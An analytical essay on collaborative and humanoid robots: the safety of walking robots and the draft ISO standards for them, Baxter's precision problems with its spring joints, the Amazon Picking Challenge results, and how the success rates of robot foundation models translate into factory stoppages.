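In August 2019 Rian Whitton, an analyst at ABI Research, said that most of the value of cobots "does not come from collaboration". He thought it came from ease of use, reprogramming, redeployment and a lower total cost than conventional systems. This is one analyst's judgement rather than a measurement, but the jobs he described support it, because a robot can do them with nobody beside it. Small companies used Universal's arms to pick and place parts and to load machines, and carmakers used them to drive screws.

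Interact Analysis partly blamed weak cobot sales on competition from small conventional robots. This also suggests that some buyers did not badly need to work within a robot's reach, since those who did would not have considered a conventional robot a substitute.

But safety and ease of use are hard to separate. A worker can teach an arm by hand only if it is safe to hold, and a factory can wheel a robot to another bench only if there is no fence to move with it. The electronics manufacturer that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed found contact safety most useful while its engineers were setting up the arms. Removing the cage also frees floor space, which is useful even if no one ever touches the robot.

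Buyers therefore probably valued safety mainly as a way to make robots cheaper and easier to install. That limits how much they would pay for it. If force limits double the cycle time of a job that people rarely approach, a fence or a scanner may well be the better purchase. Safety also gave Rethink no advantage over Universal, since both companies offered it.

### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

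Cutting the power is the simplest way to make a robot arm safe. Brakes lock the joints, and the bolted base holds the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. *Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

Force limits can't make such a fall harmless. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about seven metres a second. That is more than 25 times the speed at which a UR10e may press on a trapped hand, and the robot's whole weight would be behind it.

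In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the legs are a separate danger. Humanoids balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and when one starts to slip, the motors put a lot of energy into the legs to recover. If the recovery fails, the legs swing free and can hit someone very hard. When a reader asked why the robot could not cut its motors once it sensed a fall, Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast.

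Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. The safety record of the smallest and cheapest humanoids is weak evidence about the safety of machines big enough to do a warehouse worker's job, because weight rises with the cube of height. Doubled in every dimension, the 94 cm, 12 kg Noetix Bumi would stand 1.88 metres tall and weigh 96 kg. Brooks has an interest in this argument because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but the physics holds regardless.

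Brooks also wrote that he had once been far too close to Agility's Digit when it fell. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a version that could work outside a closed-off cell, and that until then Digit could work inside one, as other robots do. Wise had said in 2025 that there were no cooperatively safe humanoids. She complained that the industry was silent about safety and lacked even a basic emergency stop.

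Agility first changed how its Digit robot stops. Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and cuts power only afterwards, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Sitting makes sense because a robot that is already low has less far to fall.

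Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that no one could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). Like many cobot buyers, his customers want the space and convenience of having no cage, and may have little need to handle objects together with the robot.

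Digit 5 addresses part of Brooks's objection, as a serious attempt to let people and a walking robot share a building. But it works by keeping them apart, so a person would not be able to lean on the robot or hand it a part. Like an arm that brakes for passers-by, it also loses time when people come near. If someone came past every minute and the robot lost ten seconds each time, it would lose a sixth of its working day.

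The harder test is how often the robot fails to notice someone. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. A system that spotted people 99.9 per cent of the time would miss about one person a day in a warehouse with a thousand encounters a day. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safe the robots are around people. Claims Journal notes that legged robots are still less predictable, and riskier to be near, than similar wheeled ones.

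### The standard for robots that balance

No finished ISO standard covers these machines in factories. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, according to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association. The proposal, for a new standard called ISO 25785-1, came from Agility, and one of the company's employees leads the project. The drafters therefore have practical experience, but a manufacturer also has influence over the rules for its own product.

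ISO lists the document as a committee draft, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. A study group at the engineering institute IEEE named stability as its main safety concern, MIT Technology Review reported. The group wants standards bodies to agree on how to measure stability and test how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report.

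China already has a standard for humanoids. According to Robotics & Automation News (2026), it requires an emergency stop, limits on force and a safe state for the robot to enter when something goes wrong, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. Freezing works for a robot with both feet on the ground, but a robot that froze mid-stride could fall over.

Agility is selling Digit 5 before the ISO rules exist, much as Rethink sold Baxter before ISO had set force limits. In the meantime, customers can rely on their own risk assessments, as Brooks suggested in 2012. The draft rules apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so they will not cover household robots. They also deal only with the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integration, which will have to address what the robot is carrying and who is likely to walk past.

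## Precision: why factories rejected Baxter's flexible joints

The springs in Baxter's joints made the robot gentler in a collision but less precise. Brooks expected cameras and force sensing to make up for the errors, but they could do so only for some kinds.

### Accuracy, repeatability and stiffness

Suppose a robot marks the centre of a cross with a pen 30 times. If the dots all land within a tenth of a millimetre of one another but four millimetres to the left of the cross, the robot has good repeatability and poor accuracy. If they scatter by several millimetres around the cross, it is accurate on average but has poor repeatability. Stiffness, a separate property, is the force needed to push the pen aside by a given distance.

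Factories can often tolerate poor accuracy because an operator can move the arm to the right spot and store the position, and the arm then only has to return to it. Accuracy matters more when an engineer writes the program in a simulator or a camera supplies the coordinates. *Efficiently Improving and Quantifying Robot Accuracy In Situ* (Van Wyk, Falco and Cheok, 2019) reports that robot arms typically miss by several millimetres on average, but that correcting the zero settings of the joints in software removes the vast majority of the error. This works because the error is the same each time the arm returns to a position, so the correction can't remove random scatter.

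Workers taught Baxter by moving its arms to the right positions, so repeatability mattered more than accuracy.

### How a spring measures force

Matthew Williamson, Rethink's director of technology development, had worked on these joints for his doctorate at MIT. In 1995 Pratt and Williamson, in *Series Elastic Actuators*, described a version for the arms of Cog, an MIT humanoid, and for a small planetary rover. It works as follows:

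1. A motor turns a set of gears, and the gears turn one end of a spring.
2. The other end of the spring turns the joint. If something resists the joint, the spring twists.
3. A sensor measures the twist. The force in a spring is its stiffness times its deflection, F = kx, so the twist gives the force. For a rotating joint, the same rule gives torque, or turning force.
4. The controller compares this torque with the one it is supposed to produce, and turns the motor forwards or back to correct the difference.

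The spring in Pratt and Williamson's test joint had a stiffness of 34 newton-metres per radian. A twist of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, therefore produced a torque of 3.4 newton-metres, enough for a hand half a metre from the joint to push with a force of 6.8 newtons.

The spring also protects the robot and whatever it hits. Gears multiply the inertia of a motor's rotor, as felt from outside, by the square of the gear ratio. With the 66:1 gears in the test joint, anything that hit a rigid arm would have to overcome 4,356 times the rotor's inertia. A spring spreads the impact over a longer time, which lowers the peak force on the person and on the gear teeth.

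The springs also made it possible to use cheaper gears. Gears add friction, slack and uneven torque, which make force hard to control. With a spring, the motor controls force by turning one end of the spring to the right angle, and gears transmit position much more accurately than force. ASME reported that Rethink expected to use lighter motors and cheaper gearboxes for this reason, though Rethink found with its plastic gears that the savings had limits.

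### What a soft joint does to position

Pratt and Williamson acknowledged that stiff joints control position better, but thought soft joints were worth having for what they called natural tasks, such as walking. A factory arm, by contrast, has to stop in exactly the right place.

The table below compares the test spring with one ten times as stiff. In this simplified example, a single joint holds a half-kilogram part half a metre away, and the arm itself weighs nothing.

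| | Test spring | Spring ten times as stiff |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness | 34 Nm per radian | 340 Nm per radian |
| Sag at the hand | 36 mm | 3.6 mm |
| Natural rate of bouncing | 2.6 times a second | 8.3 times a second |
| Error that friction can leave at the hand | 7 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Force if the motor drives the hand 1 cm too far into an obstacle | 1.4 newtons | 14 newtons |

The controller can correct most of the sag by measuring the twist and turning the motor further. But a 1 per cent error in measuring the softer spring's twist would still leave the hand about 0.4 millimetres out of position.

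If the arm had to swing five times before it was still enough to grip, the softer spring would add almost two seconds to every stop and the stiffer one 0.6 seconds. A controller can damp the motion, but a spring also limits how hard the controller can correct errors. Mehta and Losey, in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, analysed a common arrangement in which the controller measures the load's position. The robot is guaranteed to stay stable when a person touches it only if the controller's corrections are no stiffer than the spring.

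Weak corrections also lead to poor repeatability. The friction row assumes that joint friction can resist half a newton-metre and that the controller is exactly as stiff as the spring. Within seven millimetres of the target, the softer joint's controller no longer pushes hard enough to overcome the friction, so the hand can stop anywhere in that range, depending on how it approached the target. More elaborate controllers reduce the error, but they have stability limits too.

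The last row shows why Rethink could not simply fit very stiff springs. The stiffer spring holds position ten times better, but it also pushes ten times as hard when the arm goes too far.

More conventional arms also flex somewhat. *Toward Controlling a KUKA LBR IIWA for Interactive Tracking* reports that flexing in the base joint alone can move the end of that arm by seven millimetres. An arm that flexes can still be repeatable, because it may bend by the same amount each time it carries the same load to the same place.

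### Baxter's measured repeatability

Rethink gave Baxter's accuracy as plus or minus five millimetres but published no figure for repeatability. Chen (2015) measured repeatability in *Application of the ISO 9283 Standard to Test Repeatability of the Baxter*, sending each arm to five points 30 times for each combination of three speeds and two loads. Chen recorded the 1,800 stops with 24 motion-capture cameras.

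ISO repeatability is the average distance of an arm's stops from their centre plus three standard deviations, so nearly all the stops should fall within that distance of the centre. Baxter's was 2.9 millimetres for the left arm and 3.3 for the right. Chen's figures imply that the stops averaged only 0.8 or 0.9 millimetres from the centre, but a factory has to plan for the ones that land farthest away.

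In *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots*, Bonev tested two small conventional arms, Fanuc's LR Mate and ABB's IRB 120. Chen quotes the manufacturer's specification for the PUMA 560, an older industrial arm.

| Robot | Repeatability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter, left arm | 2.9 mm | Chen, all conditions together |
| Baxter, right arm | 3.3 mm | Chen, all conditions together |
| Baxter, best and worst conditions | 1.1 mm and 7.6 mm | Chen |
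| PUMA 560 | 0.1 mm | Manufacturer's specification |
| Fanuc LR Mate | 0.040 mm | Bonev, worst result |
| ABB IRB 120 | 0.018 mm | Bonev, worst result |

Even in its best conditions, Baxter's repeatability was 11 times worse than the PUMA's specification. Measurement error can't explain the gap, because Chen put the cameras' accuracy at 0.2 millimetres, with errors always below a millimetre. By contrast, Universal's arms had the precision and repeatability of industrial robots, according to ASME.

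Chen waited two seconds after each movement before measuring. Most of the bouncing would have stopped by then, so a factory that could not spare two seconds might have seen larger errors. Slowing the right arm from full speed to a tenth of it reduced the average error from 3.0 millimetres to 2.0, but few factories could accept that loss of speed.

The tests do not show how much of the scatter came from the springs. Baxter also had cheap gears, and a rigid arm with the same gears might have been imprecise too. But the springs made cheap gears seem acceptable, so the two were part of one design decision.

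### Fitting a part into a corner

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brooks used the example of a part that has to fit into a right-angled corner.

Under position control, a fixture holds the corner in a known place and the arm moves the part to stored coordinates. The arm leaves a gap if it stops a millimetre short, and pushes the part into the wall if it goes a millimetre too far. An arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre would then press with 100 newtons, which could crack the part or shift the fixture, while an error of 0.1 millimetres would produce only ten newtons. A factory that relies on position control therefore wants both a good fixture and repeatability of about 0.1 millimetres.

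Under force control, the arm moves until it measures a chosen contact force. To seat a part in a corner, it could start a centimetre from both walls and move slowly towards one until the force reached, say, five newtons. It would keep that light pressure while sliding the part along the wall until it detected contact with the other wall, and then let go. The walls determine where the part ends up, so an arm with an error of three millimetres can still seat it exactly.

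But force control takes longer. At two centimetres a second, the arm would need half a second to reach each wall, which would add one second to a three-second cycle. Force control also needs a solid surface to touch, so it can't help an arm put a drop of glue on a bare panel. The part also has to reach the opening before the walls can guide it. If a slot leaves one millimetre of clearance on each side, an arm that is three millimetres off will hit the rim and have to search for the gap.

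### Whether factories asked for the wrong measure

Brooks thought customers demanded repeatability out of habit. In his view, they asked why Baxter lacked it because other robots had it, when they could have used force control "like a human does". He was more cautious in a 2012 talk to engineers. According to ASME, he conceded that a robot guided by force sensing was badly suited to precise work and said he did not know whether people would accept other measures.

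A company that already owned robots had paid for fixtures that held each part in a known place, so it gained little from a robot that could work without them. It had also timed its other machines to match its existing robots. An arm that searches for a surface takes longer on some cycles than on others, so a machine waiting for the part has to allow for the slowest cycle.

Customers also disliked robots that adjusted their own behaviour. Brooks said in Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014) that customers wanted to know exactly what the machine was doing and to be involved when something went wrong. Many insisted on running Baxter from the programmable controllers that had coordinated factory machines since the 1960s. Rethink had ignored those controllers at first and had to add connections to them.

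Brooks had a good answer to the complaint about speed. At one site, Baxter was still 10 or 20 per cent slower than a person after several software improvements. But it put finished products on a pile, so nobody had to wait for it, and the factory was often too hot for people to work in comfortably. If each cycle took 20 per cent longer, Baxter could match a person's eight-hour output in 9.6 hours. A pile of parts between workstations makes up for a robot's slowness, but not for its errors in placing parts.

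Rapid-Line, the Michigan metal fabricator, provides a better test of Brooks's argument. Its Baxters loaded computer-controlled machine tools, a job in which a human worker can feel a part into place. According to ASME, Rethink had turned to this kind of work because Baxter was too imprecise for packaging and most assembly. The robots still weren't precise enough and missed their marks. It isn't clear whether Rapid-Line used force control or gave the robots enough room to search, so a better setup might have worked. But Rethink had promised that ordinary workers could set up the robots. Rapid-Line's account manager, Ben Robbert, said the company hadn't written off cobots.

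Praxis Packaging Solutions, also in Michigan, had a better experience with Baxter. It had to rearrange its production lines quickly, and was one of the first customers for Baxter's Robot Positioning System. Chris Hager, Praxis's information technology manager, told Drives & Controls that no other manufacturing robot came close to Baxter's flexibility. This was an early customer's endorsement of a new product, so it is weak evidence of long-term results, but it does suggest that ASME's account was too sweeping about packaging. Precision requirements vary a lot within one industry, and a three-millimetre error can be harmless when a carton has a few centimetres to spare.

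The distributors who told Crowe the springs were to blame had shown the robots to many potential buyers. Steve Leach of Numatic said questions about repeatability came up constantly after demonstrations. Greg Selke, whose company ONExia was the first to sell a Baxter, agreed with Rethink that safety was important but said "the robots still had to be able to function".

Chen's measurements and Rapid-Line's experience show that the precision problem was real, but some of the buyers' doubts may have been superficial. Dan O'Brien of Gibson Engineering said the springs made the robots noisy, and people who heard them thought they were poor mechanisms. This gives some support to Brooks's complaint about habit, since a noisy arm can still do useful work.

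Brooks was therefore right that repeatability is a poor measure for some jobs, but he was wrong to expect factories that already used robots to stop requiring it. His argument was stronger for workshops that had never bought a robot and had no fixtures or timing to preserve. These workshops would still have needed someone to work out which steps the arm could do by touch.

### What software fixed

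Rethink's software updates improved Baxter substantially. At a conference in May 2014, Brooks showed two videos, made a year apart, of the robot doing the same pick-and-place task. The time fell from 3 minutes 20 seconds to 1 minute 33 seconds. Xconomy reported that the only difference was in how the software modelled the physics of the moving arms. Brooks compared the $25,000 robot to an iPhone that improves with each update. By then, half of Rethink's engineers were software engineers.

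The improvement is good evidence that the original software had left much of the hardware's capability unused. Rethink chose the task and filmed it at its own headquarters, but staging alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The videos showed speed, however, and factories were also complaining about position errors. Chen's tests still found errors of around three millimetres in a thesis published the following year. Chen controlled the robot through Rethink's programming kit, so the factory software may have been somewhat more accurate.

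Later research showed that software can reduce the errors of spring joints, but only the part that recurs each time the arm repeats a movement. In *Iterative Machine Learning for Precision Trajectory Tracking with Series Elastic Actuators*, Banka, Piaskowy and colleagues (2017) had a two-jointed arm repeat a movement, measured how far it strayed, and used the errors to adjust the commands for the next attempt. The errors shrank over successive runs. The method suits factory work, where an arm may repeat one movement thousands of times, but it has to learn again when the movement changes, which is a drawback for a robot that is supposed to switch jobs in minutes.

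Software can also make the hand stiffer by changing the arm's pose, because the same joints resist a push better in some poses than in others. *Adaptive Stiffness Control of Series Elastic Actuator Manipulators Based on Dynamic System*, by Guo, Zeng and colleagues, describes a method that adjusts both the pose and the controller. Mehta and Losey changed the hardware, adding a damper to absorb the bouncing, and moved the controller's position measurement to the motor's side of the spring. Together, these changes made the arm move accurately while keeping it soft to the touch.

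These results broadly support Maeder's view that Rethink could not fix the joints without designing a new robot. Ilian Bonev, who measured the conventional arms, told Crowe that Rethink had probably spent too much effort "trying to fix hardware problems through software". He said flexible arms are extremely difficult to control, especially when short cycle times are needed. Bonev co-founded the robot company Mecademic, so he had a commercial interest in the question, but the physics supports him.

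Sawyer kept the springs but was more precise than Baxter, which suggests that springs do not rule out precise work, although the improvement took Rethink years. But Gary Fox of Cox Container, a satisfied customer, said Universal's robots were "significantly faster" than Sawyer and moved more smoothly.

A forecast that software will overcome a hardware limit should therefore identify the error to be corrected. Software can remove an error that is the same every time, or one that a sensor detects while the motors still have time to respond. Rethink improved its benchmark speed by correcting this kind of error, since the arm's physics was predictable and the first model of it was poor. That was no reason to expect similar gains every year, because a better model can't make the motors stronger or the springs stiffer. It also didn't show that updates would fix the scatter in where the arm stopped.

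Cheap hardware may since have solved the problem more directly. Unitree's $3,900 two-armed robot has a quoted repeatability of 0.1 millimetres, about 30 times better than Chen measured for Baxter. If it can maintain that under load through months of factory work, factories will no longer have to accept imprecision to get a cheap arm.

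## General-purpose use: easy teaching, perception and dexterity

The fourth premise of the 2012 case was that the robot is general-purpose because anyone can teach it new jobs. But an easily taught robot may still fail when a part arrives the wrong way up. Robots that can handle such surprises may take weeks to train.

### Four meanings of "general-purpose"

A robot is reprogrammable if someone with enough skill and time can give it a different job. All industrial robots are reprogrammable by definition. A robot is quick to reteach if an ordinary worker can change its job in minutes. It copes with variation if it keeps doing the same job when the objects, their positions or the lighting change. It can do untaught tasks if it carries out an instruction for a job that nobody has shown it.

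A robot can have one of these abilities without the others. A robot vacuum can navigate almost any arrangement of furniture, but its owner can't teach it other tasks.

Suppose a robot has to take plastic tubs off a conveyor and stand them in a carton, and one tub arrives on its side.

| Ability | What it means for the packing job | What happens to the tipped tub |
|---|---|---|
| Reprogrammable | An engineer can rewrite the program for a new tub | The gripper closes where an upright tub would be, and misses or crushes it |
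| Quick to reteach | A worker can show the robot a new tub in minutes | The same, unless the worker has also taught a routine for tipped tubs |
| Copes with variation | The robot packs tubs however they arrive | The robot grips the tub differently and stands it up |
| Does untaught tasks | The robot can also fit lids when someone asks | The robot stands it up, even if it has never packed tubs before |

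Baxter's early customers found it quick to reteach for simple jobs. It also coped with some variation, since it could find a tub that had shifted and would not carry on with an empty gripper. But it probably couldn't have packed a tipped tub correctly. If the software didn't recognise the tub's new outline, Baxter would have left it on the conveyor. If the gripper did close on the tub, Baxter would have packed it sideways, because the software checked only that the gripper held something, not whether it was the right way up.

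The factory could have fitted a rail to keep the tubs upright, but Baxter was supposed to make that kind of integration unnecessary.

Humanoid makers promise more than Rethink did. Brooks quotes the chief executive of the humanoid maker Figure, who wants "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Nobody could teach a robot millions of tasks one at a time, so that plan depends on robots doing tasks they were never taught.

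### What a worker teaches by moving the arm

When a worker guides a robot's arm by hand, the controller stores where the arm moved, the order of the steps, when the gripper opened and closed and, on Baxter, the force on the gripper's fingers. This is nearly all the information the robot needs for a job that never varies.

In a good demonstration nothing goes wrong, so the robot gets no example of what to do after it drops a tub or jams one against the carton. The worker can add a routine for each mishap, but this is programming even if nobody types any code, because the worker must first think of the mishap and find some way for the robot to detect it.

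It also leaves out part presentation, which is how the parts arrive. A worker teaching the robot usually puts the part down neatly. If a conveyor delivers ten tubs a minute and one in a hundred tips over, a tipped tub will reach the robot every ten minutes on average, but a worker could finish a short lesson without seeing one.

The worker holds the robot's arm rather than the tub, so the recording also lacks what a person feels when deciding where to hold a tub and how hard to squeeze. And somebody has to choose the robot's fingers or suction cup before the lesson begins.

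Rethink's promise of training in under 30 minutes therefore applied only to the normal case. The time until the robot could work a whole shift without help would have been a more useful figure for a factory.

### Simple grippers and the Amazon Picking Challenge

Most robot hands of the 2010s were very simple. The most common type was, and still is, the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that slide together and apart. According to Brooks, the ones Rethink sold differed from those he used at Stanford in the 1970s only in having a camera in the hand. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper, which suggests that each is far from general-purpose. The other common choice was a suction cup, which needs only one suitable patch of surface. Laboratories had built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says nobody has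 made such fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

A 2015 competition measured what robots could do with this equipment. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules and results. Each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 products from the 12 bins of a warehouse shelf into a tote without human control. The organisers drew the products from a fixed set of 25, including biscuits, a spark plug, a rubber duck and a wire-mesh pencil cup. A correct pick earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how many other items shared the bin, and difficult products earned up to three extra points. Robots lost points for dropping or damaging an item or removing the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

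The table shows the top two teams, the three scoring teams that used Baxter, and the total for all 26 entrants.

| Team | Robot and gripper | Correct | Wrong | Dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO (Berlin) | Barrett arm on a mobile base, suction | 10 | 1 | 0 | 148 |
| MIT | ABB arm, suction and fingers | 7 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| Grizzly | Baxter on a mobile base, suction and fingers | 3 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
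| Team K | Baxter, suction | 4 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| Duke | Baxter, three-fingered hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All 26 teams | – | 36 | 7 | 4 | – |

The robots managed about 12 per cent of the 312 items possible across all teams. Half the teams scored nothing. Correll and colleagues put the best robot's speed at about 30 items an hour, with a failure rate of 16 per cent. A person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour with very few errors.

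Many of the failures had mundane causes. One team's robot had done well in practice runs, but in the contest it wound its own vacuum hose around its arm. The Duke team taped an umbrella to its Baxter to block the overhead lights. Some of the rubber ducks came in plastic bags, which made a dramatic difference to the vision systems. The organisers let teams choose which version to use, but a warehouse has to take whatever the supplier sends.

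The contest is strong evidence against the idea that a robot of the time could handle varied objects after a short lesson from a factory worker. Research groups had spent months preparing for 25 products, and most of them could not pick more than one. Cobots actually did much easier factory jobs, in which the same part always arrived in the same place. The contest can't show that Baxter was worse than other arms, because each team wrote its own software and the numbers are very small, and Grizzly's Baxter came third.

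Robots quickly got better at picking items from bins. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the average picking score of the top ten teams rose by 38 per cent in a year, even though the bins were more cluttered. Team Delft's robot picked nine of 12 items.

Ten years later, warehouse robots do similar work commercially. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks products from storage pods and stows them at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, perhaps 99.9 per cent. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. It copes with far more variation than any robot in the 2015 contest, but Amazon achieved this by designing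 the machine and its surroundings for one narrow kind of work.

### How robot foundation models work

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and instructions into robot motions. Developers build one common type, the vision-language-action model, in three stages:

1. They start with a network that has already learned from large amounts of text and images, so it has some information about what a teapot looks like and what people do with one.
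2. They train it on recordings of robots at work. In many of these, a person operates the robot remotely while the computer stores the camera images and the motions.
3. They fine-tune it on further demonstrations of the particular job they want done.

In the simplest version of the training, the network receives an image o and an instruction l and produces a motion π(o, l). The computer adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between this motion and the human operator's motion a, |a − π(o, l)|². When the robot works alone, it takes a new image, makes a short motion, and repeats until the job is done.

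Other developers use different data. According to Rivière and Denain, 1X derives motions from a model that generates video, and Skild AI trains in simulation across many kinds of robot body. Figure and Tesla plan to rely heavily on video of people using their own hands.

Baxter followed a list of steps it had been taught, whereas a foundation model chooses each motion from what the camera currently shows. If the demonstrations include tipped tubs, the model can learn to stand them up without anyone writing a separate routine. Operators also make mistakes and correct them, so the recordings contain some error recovery. But if the robot gets into a position unlike anything in its training, the model may choose a poor motion that makes matters worse.

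This tolerance of variation requires a lot of teaching time. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, says that developers typically record an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. At 20 seconds each, 500 repetitions would take nearly three hours even without pauses. The robot company Physical Intelligence reported using less than nine hours of data per task for most of the household tasks it demonstrated in 2025. That is impressive for such difficult tasks, but still far more than Rethink's half-hour. Holson says that each step towards wider use seems to need ten times as much data, which can turn days of collection into weeks or months (*Scientific American's He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*).

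A developer could do the long training once and sell the result to thousands of factories. A small factory would then get a robot that could handle variation and needed little teaching. This is the best reason to expect a different outcome from Baxter's, but it holds only if the robot's training carries over from one place to another.

### What the models can do

There is good evidence that broad training works better than training on a single task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned foundation model with specialist models that had each learned one task. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the foundation model did as well as the specialists or better on nearly all the tasks. The results do not show that either kind of robot is ready for a factory.

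Success rates vary greatly from task to task. The first four rows of the table below come from Rivière and Denain. The results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The laboratory results for its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, come from a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

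| Developer or model | Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Household tasks, including using a key | about 52% on average | 5 times slower than a person (key) |
| ByteDance | Threading a shoelace through eyelets | 83% | 5 times slower |
| Figure | Sorting packages for an hour | about 95% | 4 times slower |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | Human speed |
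| Gemini Robotics 2 | Picking objects up from a table | 68% | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Taking down a hanging mug | 75%, up from 29% | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox lid | 93%, up from 0% | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52%, up from 0% | – |

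The developers chose the tasks and measured the results themselves, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies. Comparing the two light bulb tasks is more informative, because the same robot with the same fingered hands did both. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, while unscrewing it starts with the bulb already in place. The large difference between the two results suggests that precise contact is still much harder for these robots than grasping and turning.

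*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the newer model in November as DeepMind's most capable of this type. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 30 per cent improvement would raise a success rate from 50 to 65 per cent. The robots also worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

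DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the line needed them, and packed them into sorted containers. A separate model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Even so, picking loose parts from a bin is well beyond what Baxter offered, and a robot that can do it needs fewer fixtures to hold parts in place.

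Developers have shown much less evidence that skills carry over to new objects and places. Rivière and Denain call this kind of generalization the main bottleneck. They found no demonstration that Physical Intelligence's robot could use its key in other locks, that ByteDance's could lace other shoes, or that Figure's could sort other kinds of packages. Physical Intelligence's models did, however, fold laundry and tidy in homes and with objects that had not appeared in training.

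General-purpose language models offer another way to get robots to do tasks they haven't been taught, because the models can interpret a very wide range of instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They did better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot, and could complete real navigation and handling tasks that way.

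In Anthropic's tests, newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and choosing suitable actions based on what they sensed, but they still could not control a humanoid without a trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, adds that the models are slow to issue each command. For now, language models seem more useful for deciding what a robot should do next than for controlling its fingers.

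### Why 96 per cent success can mean a stoppage every few minutes

A success rate counts failures per attempt, while a factory cares about how long the robot runs before someone has to help it. The average time between failures is the cycle time divided by the failure rate. Correll and colleagues put a warehouse worker's speed at 5 to 10 seconds an item. For a robot that takes 10 seconds and succeeds 96 per cent of the time:

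10 seconds / 0.04 = 250 seconds

It would fail about 14 times an hour. The next table shows the same calculation for other success rates and for a slower robot.

| Success rate | Time between failures, 10-second cycle | Time between failures, 30-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 99% | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 99.99% | 28 hours | 83 hours |

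Going from 96 to 99.9 per cent sounds like a small improvement, but it makes failures 40 times rarer.

These figures can't be applied directly to the Mercedes trial, because the result depends on what DeepMind counted as one success. If 96 per cent was the rate for a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If it was the rate for a full container of ten, the robot handled each bracket correctly about 99.6 per cent of the time, and at 10 seconds a bracket it would fail about once every 41 minutes.

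If the robot detects that it has missed a bracket, it can try again, so not every failure stops the work. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of failing, the robot would fail twice in a row on only 0.16 per cent of brackets, or about once every hour and three-quarters. In practice, a bracket wedged in a corner will probably make the second attempt fail too. Undetected failures are worse, because the wrong bracket may travel down the line before anyone finds it.

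If every failure instead needed a person for one minute, the robot would work for 250 seconds and then wait for 60, leaving it idle about a fifth of the time. One person could look after at most five such robots. At $25 an hour, that person would add $5 an hour to the cost of each robot, more than twice the total operating cost of $2 an hour that Roland Berger projects for humanoids.

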